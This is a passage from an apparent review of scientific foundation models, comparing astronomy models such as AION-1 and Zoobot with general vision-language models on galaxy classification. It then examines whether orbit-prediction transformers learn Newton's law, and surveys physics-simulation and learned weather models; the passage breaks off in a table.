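Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. A state represents dogs if its function in the system is to track dogs, and it has that function because responding to dogs made it useful in the past. On this account, when a horse in bad light activates the state, that is a mistake because the state is failing to perform its function. Some versions require an evolutionary history, which would rule out every artificial system. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. They want researchers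 to trace how later parts of a network use a state, and they regard similarity scores as insufficient.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this kind of theory to language models. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to perception and action, and links between words. They argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, which is a state's connection to the thing it is about. They think training on human feedback can provide this connection. Roughly, if people mark down false answers about Paris, then facts about Paris help shape the states that produce the answers. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

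The weakness is that raters reward what they believe, so an error common among raters shapes the model as strongly as a fact does. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding, so this objection limits the importance of their conclusion but does not refute it.

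If grounding depends on function, a text-only model can be better grounded than one trained on sensor data. A vibration model could learn only to reproduce its sensor's readings, including the faults. A text-only classifier could predict bearing wear from mechanics' notes, with its developers correcting it each time somebody takes the engine apart. On Shea's account, there is a stronger case that the classifier has states about bearings.

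## Galaxy images: astronomy models against general vision-language models

Astronomers study how galaxies form partly by looking at their shapes. They check whether a galaxy is a smooth ball or a disc with spiral arms, whether a bar of stars runs through its centre, and whether it is merging with a neighbour. People can't inspect every galaxy, since the Euclid telescope alone will image more than a billion, according to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, 2026).

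Researchers have therefore trained models for this work, and have recently tried general vision-language models on the same images. Galaxies are one of the few subjects on which researchers have given both kinds of model the same test. All the general models in these studies accept images, so the results don't apply to text-only models.

### How AION-1 turns observations into tokens

AION-1 comes from Polymathic AI, the group Ho leads. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. Two supply galaxy images, two supply detailed spectra, and the Gaia satellite supplies coarse spectra, brightnesses and positions for stars in the Milky Way. A transformer needs a sequence of tokens, but an image is a grid, a spectrum is a long list and a redshift is a single number, so AION-1 first converts each type of data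 into tokens with a different method.

For images, a separate network squeezes a picture of 96 by 96 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 cells, with four numbers in each cell, and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. The four numbers can take only 8, 5, 5 and 5 different values, and each combination is one token. A picture therefore becomes 576 tokens, about as many as a page of text. The network trains on the loss

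$$L_{\text{image}} = \sum_i \frac{(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel's recorded value, $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt value and $\sigma_i$ is the noise that the survey reports for that pixel. An error of 2 units costs 2 where the noise is 1, but only 0.125 where the noise is 4. The network therefore puts less effort into reproducing noise, provided that the survey's staff estimated the noise correctly.

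A similar network handles spectra. It puts each spectrum on a common scale of 8,704 wavelengths, compresses it to 273 positions and gives each position one of 1,024 codes. The software handles catalogue values, such as brightness and redshift, without a network. It ranks each value against the training data and sorts it into one of 1,024 bins holding roughly equal numbers of objects. A galaxy whose redshift is higher than 75% of those in the training data falls near bin 768.

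In the second step, a single transformer learns how the tokens relate. For each object, it receives up to 256 tokens and has to predict up to 128 of the others:

$$L_{\text{AION}} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \log p(x_t \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

This loss has the same form as a language model's, so AION-1 can split its probability between several possibilities instead of predicting their average. In an example from Parker and colleagues, AION-1 estimates one galaxy's redshift. Given only the galaxy's brightness in four colour bands, it spreads its probability over a wide range of redshifts. The range narrows when it also receives the image, and with the spectrum the probability concentrates around the correct value. Parker and colleagues warn that the model's samples of longer outputs, such as whole spectra, may be poorly calibrated.

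The hidden tokens often come from a different instrument than the visible ones. To predict a galaxy's spectrum from its picture, a model has to learn something about the galaxy itself, which is a good argument for training on data from several instruments at once. But some of the data depend on human theory as well as measurement. The catalogue values include redshifts calculated by the surveys' software, and sizes and shapes that astronomers obtained by fitting model profiles to the images.

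### What AION-1 and AstroCLIP get from their data

Parker and colleagues trained AION-1 in three sizes, with 300 million, 800 million and 3.1 billion weights. Training the largest took three and a half days on 288 high-end graphics processors. To test a model, they froze it and trained a small network to predict properties of about 120,000 galaxies from its representation. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

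| Model | Input | Redshift | Stellar mass | Specific star-formation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AION-1 (800 million weights) | Brightness, image | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| AION-1 (800 million weights) | Brightness, image, spectrum | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Network trained from scratch | Image | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Network trained from scratch | Spectrum | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| AstroCLIP | Image | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
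| DINOv2 | Image | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

AION-1 has the best scores, but it received brightness measurements that the image network trained from scratch did not. AstroCLIP and DINOv2 can be compared more fairly. Parker and colleagues froze both models, gave them the same three colour bands, and put the same kind of small network on top of each. The models differ in their training data, which was everyday pictures for DINOv2 and galaxy images paired with spectra of the same galaxies for AstroCLIP.

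AstroCLIP's training pulls the representations of an image and its own spectrum together and pushes other spectra away. Zhao and Ting give the usual loss for this kind of training:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{\text{match}}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{\text{match}}/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{\text{match}}$ is the similarity between an image and its own spectrum, the $s_k$ are its similarities to other galaxies' spectra, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own spectrum and of 0.5 and 0.1 to two others. With $\tau=0.2$, the matching spectrum's share is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. The image encoder can lower the loss only by picking out features of the image that help predict the spectrum, which gives the redshift almost directly.

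AstroCLIP's lead over DINOv2 is good evidence that training on data from a field's own instruments can help. It also qualifies Borrell and colleagues' finding that AstroPT did about as well as general vision models. The results may differ because AstroPT learned from images alone, while AstroCLIP also used spectra to learn which image details mattered. The test may have put DINOv2 at a slight disadvantage, because converting telescope data into ordinary colour pictures can lose faint detail.

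AION-1's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, its average $R^2$ for physical properties was about 0.5, while networks trained from scratch scored close to zero. It also classified more than 80% of galaxies correctly by shape, compared with less than 70% for a network trained from scratch. This advantage matters for rare objects, of which astronomers may have only a few hundred confirmed examples.

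With about 8,000 labelled galaxies in ten shape classes, the 800-million-weight version scored 87.2%, and the largest version did slightly worse at 86.5%. A network trained from scratch scored 80.0%, and DINOv2 scored 71.4%. Zoobot, an older and more specialised model, scored highest at 89.6%.

### Zoobot and the volunteers

Zoobot was trained on data from Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers look at galaxy images and answer a branching series of questions. Volunteers first say whether the galaxy is smooth, has features such as a disc, or has a problem with its image. Those who choose "smooth" then say how round the galaxy is, while those who see a disc may answer questions about its bar, its central bulge, and the number and winding of its spiral arms. The project combines the answers into vote shares, for example 75% for "spiral arms" and 25% for "no spiral arms".

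Zoobot takes an image and predicts these vote shares. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model*, fine-tuned it with the following loss for each question:

$$L_{\text{vote}} = -\sum_c h_c \log s_c$$

where $h_c$ is the share of volunteers who chose answer $c$ and $s_c$ is the share that Zoobot predicts. Suppose 30 of 40 volunteers see spiral arms. A prediction of 60% gives a loss of 0.61, and a prediction of 99% gives a loss of 1.16. The lowest possible loss, 0.56, comes from predicting exactly 75%. Zoobot therefore has to learn how divided people are about an image as well as which answer they prefer.

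Zoobot therefore does not fit neatly into a contrast between models trained on measurements and models trained on human opinion. Its inputs are telescope images, but its targets are about 100 million human judgements, given in answer to questions that astronomers wrote. If volunteers tend to miss faint spiral arms in blurry images, Zoobot will learn to miss them too. Its training labels also come from members of the public, although each galaxy's label combines many people's votes.

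The test on which Zoobot beat AION-1 also used labels from Galaxy Zoo. Zoobot had not seen those labels, but it had been trained on about 300,000 images with answers to a harder set of questions, and Parker and colleagues treat its score as a rough upper limit. Its lead shows that a model trained on people's answers is better at predicting such answers. AION-1 came within 2.4 percentage points of Zoobot without any of these answers in its initial training, which is arguably more impressive.

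### Zoobot against Qwen

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of model on two sets of about 45,000 galaxies. The Euclid images come from space and are sharper than the Cosmic Dawn images, which come from a telescope on the ground and are blurred by the atmosphere. For the test, they picked 1,066 Cosmic Dawn galaxies and 1,168 Euclid galaxies so that rare answers would come up often. The scores are therefore probably lower than on a random sample of galaxies.

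The three general models were open vision-language models. Each received an image, one question and the list of allowed answers, and had to reply with the letter of the answer it chose. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the correct answers to the earlier questions, so an early mistake could not send a model down the wrong branch.

| Model | Labels from the survey | Cosmic Dawn | Euclid |
|---|---|---|---|
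| Random guessing | None | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama3.2-11B Vision | None | 33.6% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B Flash | None | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 8,192 | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| Zoobot, fine-tuned | 8,192 | 66.5% | 91.3% |
| Zoobot taught by Qwen, fine-tuned | 8,192 | 70.7% | 93.1% |
| "Human" | – | 73.2% | 69.0% |

Without any training for the task, Qwen did much better than chance on average, so it evidently has some ability to judge galaxy shapes. But it never identified a bar, strong or weak, in either survey. It got every loosely wound spiral right and every medium or tightly wound one wrong, so it must have answered "loose" each time. It did well on questions that need little astronomy, such as recognising a round galaxy or detecting when a star had spoiled the image.

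Qwen gained less from fine-tuning than one might expect, scoring 55.6% on Cosmic Dawn with 512 labels and only 57.5% with 8,192. The comparison with Zoobot was uneven. Zoobot started from far more galaxy data, and Zhang and colleagues trained all of its weights and averaged three runs. For Qwen, they trained small added modules, equal to 0.3% of its weights, for one pass and reported a single run. More thorough training might narrow the gap, but it is large, at nine points on one survey and sixteen on the other.

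Larger versions of Qwen did little or no better. The models with 27 billion and 35 billion weights scored about one point lower on average than the 9-billion-weight model, and the one with 122 billion scored 0.6 points higher. Adding expert descriptions of galaxy features to the instructions barely changed overall accuracy, and making the model write down its evidence before answering lowered it by 4.2 points. Size doesn't seem to limit performance within this family. These results are weaker evidence about the leading commercial models of 2026, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

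On Euclid, Zoobot scores far higher than the "human" row, but this may not mean that it classifies galaxies better than people do. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the row, but they counted the most popular answer for each galaxy as correct, so it most likely gives the average share of volunteers who chose that answer. If so, it measures how much volunteers agree with one another and is not an upper limit on accuracy. For example, if 28 of 40 people see a weak bar, "weak bar" becomes the correct answer and the human score for that question is 70%. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100% without detecting anything that people had missed.

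Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each model matched the full vote shares, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. The taught version of Zoobot scored 0.163 on Cosmic Dawn and 0.007 on Euclid. The Euclid score is oddly low. If 40 people vote on a yes-or-no question that divides the public 70 to 30, chance differences in who votes add about 0.01 to the score. Unless each Euclid galaxy received a great many votes, 0.007 is lower than a model should be able to score against real votes. It would make sense if some of the Euclid labels were predictions from a model like Zoobot. This is only a suspicion, since Zhang and colleagues describe the labels as vote shares, but it makes the Cosmic Dawn scores safer to rely on.

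Cosmic Dawn is also the better test because Zhang and colleagues used a version of Zoobot that was released before the survey's labels. They avoided the newest version because it had trained on that survey.

### How a weak teacher helped

The most interesting result, in the next-to-last row of the table, is that Zoobot improved after learning from Qwen, even though Qwen was much worse at this task.

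The teaching starts with galaxies that nobody has labelled. Qwen gives a probability for every answer to every question, and Zoobot trains to match these probabilities. Many of the questions don't apply to a given galaxy, so each one counts in proportion to the probability that a volunteer would have reached it:

$$\rho_q = \prod_{(r,c)\ \text{on the path to}\ q} t_{r,c}$$

where $t_{r,c}$ is Qwen's probability for answer $c$ to an earlier question $r$. If Qwen gives 0.8 to "featured" and 0.9 to "not edge-on", a question about spiral arms gets a weight of 0.72. If it gives 0.15 to "smooth", the question about roundness gets a weight of only 0.15.

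To stop a mediocre teacher from damaging what Zoobot already knew, Zhang and colleagues froze Zoobot's image encoder at this stage. They trained only a small side network $A$, which adds a correction to the original representation $h$, along with the layers that turn the result into answers:

$$\tilde{h} = h + A(h)$$

The correction starts at zero, so training begins from Zoobot's own representation.

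Qwen's answers then help to select the galaxies that people should label. The method favours galaxies for which Qwen's top two answers have similar scores, and it spreads the selection over different kinds of galaxy. Zoobot then trains on the volunteers' votes for the selected galaxies, this time with all its weights free to change. At test time, a further adjustment lowers the scores of answers that the model gives too often.

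On Cosmic Dawn, Zoobot scored 66.3% with a teacher and 512 labels, almost the same as it scored with 8,192 labels and no teacher. With 8,192 labels on randomly chosen galaxies, adding the teacher raised the score from 66.5% to 69.4%, and letting Qwen guide the choice of galaxies raised it to 70.7%. The gains on Euclid were smaller.

Zoobot can learn about spirals from Qwen even though Qwen calls every spiral "loose", probably because Qwen's probabilities contain more information than its final answers. Qwen might give "tight" a probability of 5% for one galaxy and 25% for another, and choose "loose" both times. Zoobot can learn from the difference, and the volunteers' votes can later correct the overall level of the probabilities. If this explanation is right, a model trained on text and everyday pictures had learned something useful about galaxy shapes that a model trained on galaxy images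 and votes had not.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen's answers were generally more often correct when it gave its chosen letter a higher probability. They call this reasonable calibration, but calibration also requires the probabilities to match how often the answers are correct. A model that is right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident, and 40% of the time when it is 50% confident, shows the same trend but is overconfident. The trend is enough for deciding which galaxies to send to volunteers, but counting barred galaxies from the model's probabilities requires those probabilities to be accurate.

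### Where general models did better

Other studies are more favourable to general models. The boldest claim is the title of a 2026 paper by Chiaberge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification*. The study used 41 simulated galaxies, 24 of which were mergers. Simulation has the great advantage that the right answer comes from the galaxy's simulated history rather than a vote.

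The classifiers were four small vision-language models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, with up to four differently worded prompts each, which made fifteen in all. Taken singly, they were poor. On average they recognised 55% of mergers and 54% of non-mergers, hardly better than tossing a coin, and a simple majority vote got 65.9% of the galaxies right. Chiaberge and colleagues then weighted each vote by how reliable the classifier had been:

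$$\frac{P(\text{merger}\mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{isolated}\mid \text{votes})} = \frac{f}{1-f}\prod_i \frac{P(v_i\mid \text{merger})}{P(v_i\mid \text{isolated})}$$

where $f$ is the share of mergers in the sample and $v_i$ is the vote of classifier $i$. One version of Gemma called 92% of mergers "merger", but also 73% of the other galaxies, so its "merger" vote raises the odds by a factor of only 1.25. With such weights, the group was right about 25 of the 30 galaxies on which it was confident, or 83.3%. A panel of 14 trained people had scored 85% on the same galaxies.

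The weights are the weak point because Chiaberge and colleagues calculated them from the same 41 galaxies and nine fake mergers on which they then scored the group. One Qwen classifier called 3 of the 24 real mergers "merger", and 8 of the 26 other galaxies. The formula therefore treats its "merger" vote as evidence against a merger, multiplying the odds by 0.41. With so few galaxies, this pattern could easily be chance, and the weight might make the group less accurate on new galaxies.

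The 83.3% also comes from a different calculation than the human score. The study of the human panel treated each person's reliability as uncertain, while Chiaberge and colleagues fixed each model's reliability at its measured value. When they followed the earlier method exactly, the models' accuracy fell to 74.4%. The models also confidently identified only 58.3% of the mergers when their reliability was fixed, or 66.7% with the earlier method, compared with 85% for people. It is remarkable that models small enough for a home computer come this close, but "human-expert accuracy" is too strong a description of a result that depends on one statistical choice and 41 galaxies.

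A much larger study examined ultra-faint dwarf galaxies, small companions of the Milky Way that help to test theories of dark matter. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini diagnostic plots for 43,677 candidates and nearly the same written instructions that volunteers had received. They also tested it on 57 known dwarfs, and it recognised 55. Among candidates on which the volunteers had largely agreed, they had accepted 95% of those the model called dwarfs, and the model found 89% of all those they had accepted.

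This is impressive for a model with no training on the task, and it suggests that GPT-5-mini could do a first sift, but not much more. It labelled 12,599 candidates as dwarfs, which is more than astronomers can follow up. They would need a reliable ranking, which Tanoglidis and colleagues could not get. The model marked only 135 of those candidates as high-confidence. The team also ran it ten times on each of 4,000 candidates and counted the "dwarf" answers, but candidates with the same count had received widely different shares of human votes. Zhang and colleagues had more success measuring a model's confidence, perhaps because they used the probabilities of the answer letters instead of asking the model how sure it was. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed.

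Simone Riggi's and Mariia Drozdova's groups have tried vision-language models on radio astronomy, and Drozdova's group looked at how much the prompt's wording affects the answers. In a 2025 *Nature Astronomy* paper, researchers gave Gemini a few examples and had it classify transients, which are objects that suddenly appear or change brightness. Tanoglidis and colleagues think earlier studies of vision-language models in astronomy mostly used fairly clean single images, and that real searches are harder.

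General models therefore do best when the categories are clear, and they can be used without any labels. But neither Chiaberge and colleagues nor Tanoglidis and colleagues ran an astronomy model on the same galaxies, so their results don't contradict Zoobot's better performance.

### What a random test split can hide

Zhao and Ting reviewed astronomy's own models in August 2026 and concluded that many have the architecture of a foundation model but don't show the transfer that should define one. They found few clear wins over ordinary networks trained directly on a task, at least where labels are plentiful. Many of the reported gains also come from uneven comparisons. To show that pretraining helps, researchers would have to compare two models that differ only in pretraining, using the same labels, the same small network on top and the same test. AION-1's table doesn't meet this standard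 because the rival image network was given less data.

As with AstroPT, many of the test labels are calculated. AION-1's stellar masses, for example, come from fitting a physical model to each galaxy's light, so a network scores highest if it reproduces any systematic errors in the fit.

Zhao and Ting's most important criticism concerns how researchers choose their test data. Usually they shuffle all the galaxies, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. The test galaxies are new to the model, but they come from the same telescopes and the same part of the sky as the training galaxies and were selected by the same rules, so a shortcut that works in training will work just as well in the test.

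Suppose a survey uses two cameras. Camera A photographed 450 spirals and 50 smooth galaxies, and camera B photographed 50 spirals and 450 smooth ones. A model that has learned only to tell the cameras apart, from some faint pattern in the background, can label every image from A "spiral" and every image from B "smooth". It will score about 90% on a random fifth of the data. If the survey then adds camera C, which photographs equal numbers of both types, the model has no useful information about the new images and its accuracy on them falls to about 50%. The first test would not have revealed this problem, however large the sample was.

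Real networks have failed in much this way. Chiaberge and colleagues cite a 2019 galaxy merger classifier that was 91.5% accurate on the survey it was trained on. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% when its developers applied it across two different data sets, and it was 53.0% on simulated galaxies. Learning directly from telescope images did not prevent this failure, and the network may have fitted too closely to one instrument.

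Zhao and Ting want researchers to hold out a whole instrument, region of the sky or type of object from training, then check whether the model's accuracy and stated uncertainty hold up on it. One encouraging case they mention is SpecCLIP, a model of stellar spectra that adapted to a new survey with only a handful of labels, although it did worse on rare kinds of star. They consider models trained on simulations, such as Walrus, the closest so far to having learned transferable physics, but only where the equations are known and the data are clean. They think transfer has worked best in language, which counts somewhat against the view that text is the poorer foundation.

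AION-1 would be especially hard to use with a new camera. Its image tokeniser has nine colour channels, five for one survey and four for the other. Images from a third telescope would have to go through channels meant for different filters, unless the developers retrained the tokeniser. A general vision-language model accepts any ordinary picture, which is one reason Qwen could process images from both of Zhang and colleagues' surveys without preparation.

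Their Cosmic Dawn test comes closest to what Zhao and Ting ask for, because the older Zoobot had never seen that survey. Zoobot scored 60.3% with 512 new labels and no teacher, and Qwen scored 52.2% with no new labels. Zoobot's earlier training carried over, but it needed those labels before it could answer the new survey's questions at all. None of these comparisons trained a domain model on one telescope's labels and then tested it on another telescope's without giving it new labels. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much the model has learned about galaxies and how much about the cameras that photographed them.

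## Orbits, fluids and storms: accurate prediction without the physical law

Astronomers have no equation for what a galaxy should look like, so it is hard to tell how much a galaxy model has learned about galaxies. Planets are a simpler case because physicists know the law that governs their motion and can check whether a model has learned it.

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain the ellipses and had little use beyond orbits. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that pulls any two bodies together:

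$$\vec F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}\,\vec e_r$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them, $G$ is a constant and $\vec e_r$ is the direction of the pull. The same law also covers tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits gets as far as Newton.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token, so that a transformer with 109 million weights could predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

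### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some explanations over others when several fit the examples. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16 (doubling each time) or 14 (adding 2, then 4, then 6). Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's physics should prefer explanations in Newton's terms.

The researchers first defined a solar system's state as what a Newtonian would need to know about it at a given moment, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the right answer was a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the orbit model on each dataset and tested all 100 copies on the same new orbits.

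For any two orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probe measures how closely the copies' answers agree:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$. Suppose there are only three copies, and they answer 2, 5 and 1 for the first orbit. If they also answer 2, 5 and 1 for the second, the score is 0, the highest possible. If they answer 4, 1 and 3, the score is −8. A model that works from Newton's state should score close to 0 when two orbits have nearly the same state, and lower when the states differ. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

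The orbit model did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in almost the same state.

### Looking for Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the orbit model had learned the physical law. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They repeated the fine-tuning with about 10,000 simulated systems, this time predicting only the size of the force. Then they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the predictions followed in five samples.

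| Sample | Formula fitted to the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \dfrac{r}{1+m_2r}\left(1.45+\sin\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |
| Newton's law | $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The second and fifth vary by less than a factor of two, whatever the masses, although the simulated planets' distances varied enough to change the real force nearly 20,000-fold. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law all five times.

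The five absurd formulas suggest that the model's predictions followed no single law. It would be a mistake to infer that the network stores five such laws, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, including bad guesses.

General language models have presumably read Newton's law many times, so Vafa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. A physicist who guessed that they were forces could solve this easily. The masses don't change within a system, so $F=k/r^2$, and one known force gives $k$, which gives all the other forces.

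Most of the answers were poor, though the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the orbit model's. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. Still, a model trained on text that states a law can evidently fail to apply it when nobody mentions it.

### Whether the test was fair

The oracle received the masses directly, an advantage the orbit model lacked. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. The force does depend on that mass, so even Newton couldn't have calculated the force from the path alone.

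Vafa and colleagues addressed much of this problem. In the symbolic-regression test, they revealed two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies similar in mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion around their common centre. This model did no better on the probe, and its formula was $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$. That force weakens with distance, as gravity does, but at the wrong rate.

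A second objection is that 100 examples may be too few to reveal what the model had learned. But developers promote foundation models as a starting point for new tasks with little data, so this is a reasonable test. The probe's results also had some practical value in the board game Othello, where networks that did better on it tended to do better at other tasks that depended on the board.

The Othello networks suggest why the orbit model fell short. They had trained on lists of moves, and nearly every move they produced was legal. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Its training had rewarded legal moves, and it had learned just enough about the board to find them. Similarly, a network can predict orbits from ellipses without calculating a force.

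### Recovering the law by changing the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to representing positions as tokens. Neighbouring bins start training with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its vector in Vafa and colleagues' trained model, the $R^2$ was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can't calculate distances reliably, let alone $1/r^2$.

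They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks better at recovering from their own errors, and they then predicted more accurately than the best token-based network.

But it had still learned Kepler's ellipses. When the network could see 100 past positions, its representation contained the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only the last two, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step $\Delta t$,

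$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,\qquad \vec a_t=-GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. Without a longer history to fit a curve to, the network has to calculate the bend, which is the effect of the force.

This shows that a standard transformer can represent gravity, but it is less of a discovery than it sounds. The same formula can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, so the force should be easy to read from any network that accurately predicts the third position from the other two. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two. Their suns also all had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finally, the probe tests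 whether a network uses the force in a new task, and reading the force from the representation doesn't show that it would.

The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions. An engineer who picked the more accurate model would have picked Kepler's.

Graph networks build in more of the physics. They represent each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link, and they calculate motion from

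$$m_i\,\vec a_i=\sum_{j\neq i} f(\text{body } i,\ \text{body } j)$$

where the network has to learn only the function $f$, the force between two bodies. In 2023 Pablo Lemos, Shirley Ho and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity with such a network. As Vafa and colleagues point out, they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design. In both successes, then, people supplied part of the physics and the data supplied the rest.

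### Walrus and the Well

Polymathic AI hopes that training on many kinds of physics can do some of this work instead. It trained its fluid model, Walrus, on the Well, the 15 terabytes of simulations mentioned earlier. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 datasets, while the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* counts 19 scenarios. The scenarios include merging neutron stars, sound waves in a maze and particles in a fluid that turn chemical energy into motion.

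For each scenario, a computer solved the physicists' equations step by step on a grid. A sensor can record something that nobody expected, whereas a simulation contains only what follows from the equations and the way the computer solves them, even if turbulence makes the result hard to foresee. If the equations leave out a process that matters in real supernovae, Walrus can't learn about it from the simulations, and testing the model on more of them won't expose the gap. Zhao and Ting add that noise, calibration and the mix of objects may differ between simulated data and data from a real instrument.

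One dataset comes closer to measurement because its simulations of a shallow ocean covering an Earth-like planet start from records of the real atmosphere. Simulations also have advantages over sensors, since their values have no measurement noise and researchers can vary the conditions freely. Some simulations take months on a supercomputer, and the main purpose of a model like Walrus is to approximate them quickly, so its users want it to match the equations.

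Ohana and colleagues trained four standard networks to show how hard the task is. They scored them with an error measure that is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for always predicting the average value:

$$\text{VRMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{average of }(u-\hat u)^2}{\text{average of }(u-\bar u)^2}}$$

where $u$ is the simulated value, $\hat u$ is the prediction and $\bar u$ is the average. These are some results for the network that was most often the best at predicting the next step:

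| Simulation | Next step | Steps 6–12 | Steps 13–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ocean on an Earth-like planet | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Hot and cold gas mixing (2D) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.22 | Over 10 | Over 10 |

For the longer forecasts, the network had to use its own predictions as input, and its errors built up as they did in Liu and colleagues' first orbit models. On the heated fluid, its error was soon more than ten times that of guessing the average. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the long forecasts always began at the start of a simulation. Each network trained for at most 12 hours on a single processor, so the scores are a starting point for models like Walrus, not a limit on what they can do.

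Walrus's developers claim that it can handle systems from exploding stars to Wi-Fi signals and bacteria. But the Well uses regular grids and many two-dimensional simulations, while engineers mostly deal with three-dimensional flows around complicated shapes, so good results on the Well would not guarantee good results on those flows.

### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the strongest practical success for learned models of physical systems. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based forecast that researchers usually treat as the standard. In 2025 it also put a learned model, AIFS ENS, into operation, according to a newsletter article cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026).

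Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by correcting a physics model's output with observations, so their training data combine simulation and measurement. They usually also need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can start a forecast. Models that work directly from observations have only begun to appear.

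Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of Google's learned models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly, so that their spread shows the uncertainty. They measured accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

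where $y$ is the observed temperature and $X$ and $X'$ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, so an ensemble that is confidently wrong scores badly. The results are for temperatures over land in 2022.

| | Physics-based ensemble | Same, with statistical correction | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
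|---|---|---|---|---|
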